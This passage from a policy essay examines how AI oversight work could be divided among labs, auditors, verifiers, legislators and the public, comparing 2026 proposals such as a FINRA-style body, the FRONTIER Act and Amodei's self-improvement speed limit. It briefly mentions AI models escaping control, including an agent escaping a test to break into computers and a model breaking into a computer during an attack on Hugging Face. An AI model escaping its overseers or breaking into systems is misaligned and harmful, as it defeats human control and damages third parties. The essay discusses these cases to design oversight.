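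Even that might not be enough for much more capable AI. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a theoretical companion paper about a superintelligent system with public authority, argues that all the usual checks assume overseers can understand what they oversee. Once they can't, checks that used to work separately start to fail together, and a judge can't help an auditor if neither understands the system. No lab's model holds that kind of authority now, so the argument is a warning about what might happen. It is still a reason to settle the connections between overseers while people can follow most of what the models do.

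### Citizens as spectators

A system could connect its experts well and still leave everybody else out. Owen and Smith object in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn* that some versions of the systemic approach could rate a system as deliberative even if citizens never reasoned with one another. Their clearest example is a sequence sketched by the political theorist Robert Goodin, in which politicians argue within their party, debate in parliament, campaign, and bargain after the election. Each stage has some virtue of good deliberation, but citizens only vote.

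In the equivalent for AI, METR would get full access, the UK institute would publish every test, senators would ask well-prepared questions, and the labs would fix each fault within a week. This would be far better than what exists now, but the public would still only read about it in the news.

Owen and Smith give two reasons why something would still be missing. People who reason together can find reasons none of them had at the start, so officials can't get the same result by collecting existing opinions. Citizens who take part can also see themselves as equals who share in making the rules, which is much of what deliberative democracy was meant to achieve.

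Owen and Smith also object to adding up gains and losses across different people. The theorist John Dryzek argued that the rhetoric of Pauline Hanson, a populist Australian politician, made the country's politics more deliberative overall by bringing neglected views into the open. They reply that the vulnerable groups she attacked lost some of their standing as equals in the process. Judging AI governance by its overall effect could hide similar harms, because an arrangement could become better informed and more careful on average while still ignoring the artists whose work trained the models, or the families who live next to a data centre.

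As one remedy, Owen and Smith consider a "deliberative minimum" that every part of the system must meet, with exceptions for people protesting against serious injustice. Mansbridge and colleagues are closer to this position than the dispute suggests. They too want the parts judged, and they say that a system must not exclude citizens without a justification that those citizens could reasonably accept. Owen and Smith object that such criteria are too loose to settle a real case. In AI, for example, a lab could say that it excludes the public from release decisions because the evidence is dangerous to publish, and people would disagree about whether that justification is reasonable.

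How much participation one should demand depends on the decision. Dean (2023), in *Deliberating like a state*, points out that theorists mostly developed their ideas about participation for law-making, and doubts that they carry over simply to public administration, which much of AI oversight resembles. Citizens would add little to a test of whether a filter blocks questions about nerve agents. They have a much stronger claim to take part in deciding how large a risk of mass death is acceptable in return for faster medical research, because that depends on what people value as well as on technical facts.

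Owen and Smith's objection therefore applies most strongly to one of the seven jobs, setting the risk limit. Labs currently set their own, and legislators who require a lab to follow its own framework have left that decision with the lab. Even an excellent auditor can't fix this, because an auditor checks whether a lab stays within the limit and has no mandate to ask whether the public would have chosen it.

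### A duty to answer

The parties can make up for one another's defects only if what one learns reaches another that can use it. Mansbridge and colleagues describe two cases in which organisers left this to chance. British Columbia held a citizens' assembly on electoral reform and then a referendum on its proposal, but the assembly had no budget for explaining the proposal to voters. The local press did some of the explaining, and 58% voted in favour, just short of the 60% required. Ontario followed much the same process, but press coverage was less informative and only 37% voted in favour. Other differences between the provinces may explain part of the gap, but in both, voters had to rely mainly on journalists to learn the reasons for the assembly's recommendation.

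Most of the connections in AI governance are just as loose.

| What happens | Who could respond | Must they? |
|---|---|---|
| A Senate hearing exposes a danger | The lab | No |
| The public comments on a White House plan | The White House | No |
| A British or American institute warns about a model | The lab | No |
| The European Commission finds a serious risk | The lab | Yes, if the Commission orders it to act |
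| An auditor finds a weak control | The lab's board committee | Under the accord, by promise only |
| A lab breaks its own framework | California's attorney general | No, but he can sue |

A promise to reply would improve consultations, and a legal duty to reply would improve hearings. Suppose a Senate committee hears from small water utilities that have no security staff, and finds that labs release models capable of hacking without considering them. Each lab would have 60 days to say publicly what it will change, or why it will change nothing. An auditor with access to the company would check whether the reply was true. If it was materially misleading, an attorney general could take the lab to court. The utilities could also return to the committee and say that the lab had missed the point.

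In this example, the utilities get an answer, the committee gets facts that an outsider has checked, and the auditor gets a question that the lab didn't choose, but none of them gains the power to overrule the lab. The duty would also have drawbacks. A hostile committee could overwhelm a company with demands, and some honest answers would help attackers. Congress could limit the duty to findings that members of both parties endorse and let a lab give sensitive details to the auditor alone.

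Abiri wants institutions that people already recognise, such as legislatures and agencies, to adopt the rules for AI, explain them in familiar language, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Whoever adopts the rules should have to consider what the public proposed and justify any departure from it. Challenges have to go to somebody impartial who can see the evidence and whose jurisdiction doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, or people will learn that the process is only for show.

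Meta's Oversight Board, a private, court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary. But it can't justify Meta having so much power over public debate in the first place. Similarly, a lab's advisory panel couldn't justify leaving the decision to build a dangerous model to the lab.

The proposals rely on institutions that people already trust, but in the United States most people have little confidence in the government's handling of AI. Abiri also argues that legitimacy is local, so a shared set of rules for a model could have additions for each country. That suits questions about what a chatbot may say, but not limits on dangerous abilities, because an agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a computer in Canberra regardless of Australia's additions.

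A duty to answer is also worth little if the answers are empty. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking every lab three questions: who inside can stop a system and who answers for letting it go ahead, who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer contains a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop the system. Somebody should have used or tested that power, and if nobody has, the lab should admit it.

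One proposal for making the arrangement legitimate is for every lab to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. Checking would not have to be faster than building. The two figures would show whether a lab has "review debt", meaning that it is starting on the next model while serious questions about the last one remain open. A lab could publish both figures now, without waiting for its rivals or a law, and without revealing how its models work.

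This is an attractive first step because it is cheap and hard to fake with a well-written paragraph. The case for it is weaker where Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on history. They list fifty older safeguards, from referees to quarantine, and find that nearly all began as one small rule. But they chose the list themselves, and it consists largely of rules that people still remember, so it can't show how many small rules led to nothing. They also hope customers will reward labs that answer, but admit this won't happen unless buyers start to ask. Three of them disclose in the paper that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them a stake in the idea.

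Their three questions also leave out most of the public, because they cover who can stop a lab but not whether the people at risk had any say in the limit. A lab could name its decision-maker, prove that an outsider can halt its training runs, and still impose a risk that nobody outside the company had agreed to. A fourth question could be who set the limit, whom they consulted and what those people said. Today a lab would have to answer that its own staff chose the limit, perhaps after talking to other experts.

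## How would the leading proposals divide the work differently?

Labs still set their own risk limits and decide whether to release their models, but five proposals under discussion in 2026 would give some of this work to others, including an industry body, private verifiers and several arms of the federal government. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that leading lab heads agree that the United States should set the terms and that strict rules should cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. They disagree about whether the government should have the final say.

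### An industry body like FINRA

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers. AI companies would fund the body, and the federal government would oversee it. It would write benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Labs would share their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown, as Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports.

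FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) adds that FINRA licenses the people who sell securities and watches trading for manipulation. FINRA's power comes from Congress. The 1938 Maloney Act allowed brokers to police themselves through associations overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Congress later made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business.

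The SEC must approve almost all of FINRA's rules, hears appeals from firms FINRA punishes, and can revoke FINRA's registration. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may not use that much government power unsupervised. A private AI body would probably also need a public agency to supervise it if it wanted to expel a lab.

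The plan's main attraction is speed. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026, while Congress has agreed on very little after years of trying. The body could also match what labs pay testers and update its tests without waiting for a new law.

But until Congress acts, the body would lack the compulsory membership that gives FINRA its power. It would also have far fewer members. FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can risk upsetting one. If six labs shared the body's costs equally, each would supply about 17% of the budget, and its managers would be reluctant to drive one away. A slowdown agreed among competitors might also break antitrust law unless a public authority supervised it.

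Supporters can reply that the voluntary stage is a start, and that Congress would find it easier to make working tests compulsory than to invent them. That is plausible, but Hadfield and Freedman warn in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that self-regulation can also weaken political support for binding rules by making an industry look accountable. The risk seems real here, because the White House accord already lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

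*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing support for the idea within a week. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Elon Musk suggested instead that American and Chinese labs test one another's models. This would bring in some of the best testers in the world, but each lab would have a motive to find fault with its rivals and a chance to learn their secrets.

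### Private verifiers with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for a similar design, calls the private regulators independent verification organisations.

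Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argue that governments know too little about the technology to turn a demand such as "make AI safe" into technical requirements. They say companies have the knowledge but no right to decide for everyone else how much danger is acceptable in return for faster innovation. Under this proposal, therefore, elected officials would set the outcomes, and the verifiers would design and run the tests. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if it misled the public, lost its independence or fell behind the technology.

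This proposal goes furthest in taking the first job, setting the risk limit, away from labs. But it depends on the government saying what it wants precisely enough for a verifier to check. That is easier for harms people can count, such as how often a chatbot gives a child advice on self-harm, than for the chance that a model escapes human control.

Competition could also make verifiers lenient, because a lab would rather hire one that passes its models. Drivers likewise prefer garages that pass their cars. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. State licensing of the stations did not solve the problem.

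Advocates of licensed verifiers answer that a bad one would lose its licence. If leniency earns a verifier an extra $2 million a year and its licence is worth $20 million, the threat works only when the verifier expects a more than 10% chance each year of losing the licence. An inspector can catch a lenient garage by sending it a car with a known fault and seeing whether the car passes. But a verifier that is lenient about catastrophic risks might be wrong for years without a catastrophe happening. The government would therefore have to repeat some of the verifiers' work, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

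Verification could also be voluntary but rewarded. Under an Ohio bill, a developer that had submitted to a licensed verifier would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, so an injured person would have to prove otherwise. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally offered certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Hadfield and Freedman expect insurers and government buyers to favour verified developers as well.

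These rewards would persuade labs to take part voluntarily, but they would weaken the seventh job, imposing a penalty or remedy. Victims already struggle to prove what happened inside a lab. The verifier's records might help victims if a court made the lab hand them over, but a lenient verifier's records would mostly help the lab.

According to a CalMatters story on LAist (2026), California wants mandatory audits in addition to its new verifier standards and registry of evaluators, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A mandate would stop labs from opting out of audits, but they could still shop for a lenient auditor.

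### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives would make licensed verification compulsory. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with the company's size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divide the seven jobs as follows:

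1. Setting a risk limit: large developers write their own thresholds, within minimum requirements from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
2. Testing: the developer assesses its models and must explain how it uses a third party to do so.
3. Deciding on release: the developer decides, but the Commerce Secretary can stop a model in an emergency.
4. Verifying claims: an auditor checks every year whether a large developer follows its framework. At a very large one, a licensed verifier also judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months.
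5. Informing the public: developers publish redacted versions of these reports, and a report on each new model no later than its release.
6. Hearing those affected: anyone can comment on the Under Secretary's draft rules, and members of the public can report safety incidents.
7. Imposing a penalty: fines reach $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order.

The fourth job changes the most. An ordinary auditor must pass a lab that follows a weak framework, but the licensed verifier could say that the framework itself is inadequate. It would send its report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the lab couldn't ask for softer wording first. The lab would then have 14 days to say what it will do about each recommendation, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that is enough. This process comes close to a real duty to answer.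 The bill doesn't list rejecting the advice as a violation, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory.

The bill also provides a neutral referee for disputes over redactions, which have lacked one. If an attorney general thinks a lab has cut too much from a verifier's report, the Under Secretary can read the full text and decide.

The emergency power would have improved on the government's ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026. To issue an order, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and explain in writing what the risk is and what would lift the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The lab could challenge either at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds,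 although a government determined to act might describe its grounds differently.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that officials would learn a great deal but could act only on large events. A lab would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours if a model escaped its control, even if the model harmed nobody. But a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have been reportable, but the Secretary probably couldn't have halted the tests. The reporting section also doesn't require a lab to notify the owner of a computer that its model broke into.

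Under the bill, the verifier must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $400 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model would pass if the verifier only compared the two figures. Many people would refuse a 1% chance of such a disaster for almost any benefit, especially if the benefits went mainly to others. The bill therefore creates a loose public standard for acceptable risk, and private verifiers would have to decide what it means.

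The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them. If more efficient training methods made it possible to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law would not cover the companies that built them until Congress changed it.

### Would the bill's verifiers be strict?

A very large developer would still choose its verifier, but the bill gives the verifier an incentive to report weaknesses. If a verified model turns out to be inadequately protected, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the lab failed to make. The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment at any time to check earlier findings, much like the re-checks in Gujarat.

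Another clause, by contrast, would bar anyone from suing a licensed verifier over a catastrophe it failed to prevent, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the clause would leave only the Under Secretary to punish a verifier that was merely careless, and the Commerce Secretary, a presidential appointee, chooses the Under Secretary.

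It's also uncertain whether verifiers could do what the bill would require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the obligations listed in a similar OpenAI blueprint form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Somebody has to develop reliable audit methods before a law can usefully require audits. The bill partly allows for this, because the duty to hire a verifier would start a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first available one. An Under Secretary under pressure to show progress might still license one too soon.

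### What states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to undergo audits, report incidents or be transparent about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors say the clause targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. An earlier, broader draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

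One national rule would be simpler for labs and would protect people in states that have passed no AI laws. It would also leave one government in charge, which is risky when that government has already silenced its own testing institute. To keep the states involved, the bill would let their attorneys general enforce the federal rules. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. An administration friendly to a lab could delay California's case for years by filing a weak one of its own.

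LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Other AI bills were also moving slowly. None of the 11 that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

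### The bill that one objection stopped

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests of new models before release (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). A Republican objection blocked it on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. When a senator asks to pass a bill without a vote, any other senator can block it by objecting. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

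Warner's July 2026 package shows how compulsory testing could work, though the September bill may differ. One part, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. Trump's June 2026 order let labs decide whether to give that access.

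A July bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines a frontier model by how well it performs tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety, so it would cover a cheap but dangerous model that the FRONTIER Act would miss. But a developer may not know whether the law applies until somebody has tested the model.

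Compulsory access would cover labs that avoid voluntary tests. Opponents of stricter rules fear that such rules would help China overtake American companies. Warner said in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can have stronger safety without losing the race. He is probably right about this kind of test, because three weeks is short compared with the time a lab spends building a model.

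A test still achieves little if the lab can ignore the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a draft bill that would have gone further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. By the end of the month, Everett and Gold thought it unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

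### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a stronger public regulator than Hassabis does. In June 2026 he called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they fly, with the power to block a model's release from the start. His November outline lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He would let the government block risky training but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

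The limit on self-improvement is the newest idea. A lab that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Evaluators could use that time to find out whether the model was trustworthy. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). A 90-day wait would allow at most about four steps a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. Anthropic's version is therefore a modest restraint, which is understandable while its rivals have promised nothing similar.

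Amodei's best argument is that a law can slow every lab at once, so a lab that waits loses much less ground to its rivals. The law would not cover foreign labs, so he also wants a safety agreement with China and continued export controls.

The rule would be hard to write. A lab could avoid it by releasing ten slightly better models instead of one much better one, unless the law counted their combined improvement. Inspectors would also have to know which model wrote which piece of code, though evaluators working inside the lab could check this. Even a rough limit may be better than none if AI is about to do most AI research. But Amodei has published principles rather than a bill, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

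### Who would benefit from the rules?

David Sacks, a member of the White House task force, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the industry it was meant to restrain.

The objection that big companies might want rules that small rivals can't afford is weak against the FRONTIER Act, because a lab needs an auditor only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI. A $1 million audit would be 0.1% of that sum. The objection is stronger against a speed limit. If every lab has to wait 90 days, the leader needn't fear that a rival will suddenly overtake it by letting AI improve itself faster. But the leader would usually have to wait first, while rivals caught up by ordinary means.

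It is more reasonable to suspect that companies accept regulation in order to soften it. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's mandatory outside reviews, as CBS News reported, about two weeks before California's attorney general subpoenaed the company. The bill would restrict state safety laws and let labs choose their verifiers. It would probably not end the California lawsuit, because it preserves laws that apply to businesses in general, but a lab has obvious reasons to prefer one federal regulator to fifty state ones. Anthropic wants narrower limits on state law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would leave states free to regulate matters outside the federal law's safety functions, such as child safety and consumer protection.

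Critics on the left share the worry about capture but draw a different conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. This is the better conclusion because labs already write their own limits and choose their own auditors, so rejecting a law because they support it would leave them with more power than most of these proposals would. Legislators can accept a lab's idea and still change who appoints the verifiers, who sets the limit and who can sue.

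### A part for the public

All five proposals would strengthen experts or officials, and most include little about the people who bear the risk. The FRONTIER Act gives them the most definite role. The minimum requirements for labs' frameworks would be a binding federal rule, so the Under Secretary would have to consider public comments on them or risk losing in court. Someone who thinks a 1% chance of disaster is too high could therefore say so in a comment that might affect the rule. But the Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer, and only "may" review those from the public.

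Under the licensed-verifier proposal, the public would take part only through elections, since elected officials would set the outcomes. A FINRA-style body could give the public a larger role if Congress copied all of FINRA's legal position, because the SEC generally invites comments before it approves a change to FINRA's rules. None of Amodei's five principles concerns public participation.

| Proposal | Unfilled job it would fill | What would remain with the lab | Part for the public |
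|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | Shared tests and benchmarks; penalties only if Congress makes membership compulsory | Release, and at first the choice to take part | None unless Congress adds one, such as comments on rules |
| Licensed verifiers | A public risk limit and outside verification | Release, and the choice of verifier | Indirect, through elected officials |
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory verification, emergency stops and federal penalties | Its own thresholds, ordinary release decisions and the choice of verifier | Comments on rules, and incident reports that officials may review |
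| Warner's 21-day access rule | Compulsory government testing before release | The response to the results, unless another law requires repairs | None |
| Amodei's outline | Compulsory outside testing, a brake on self-improvement and a public power to block training | Decisions that the government does not block | None in the five principles |
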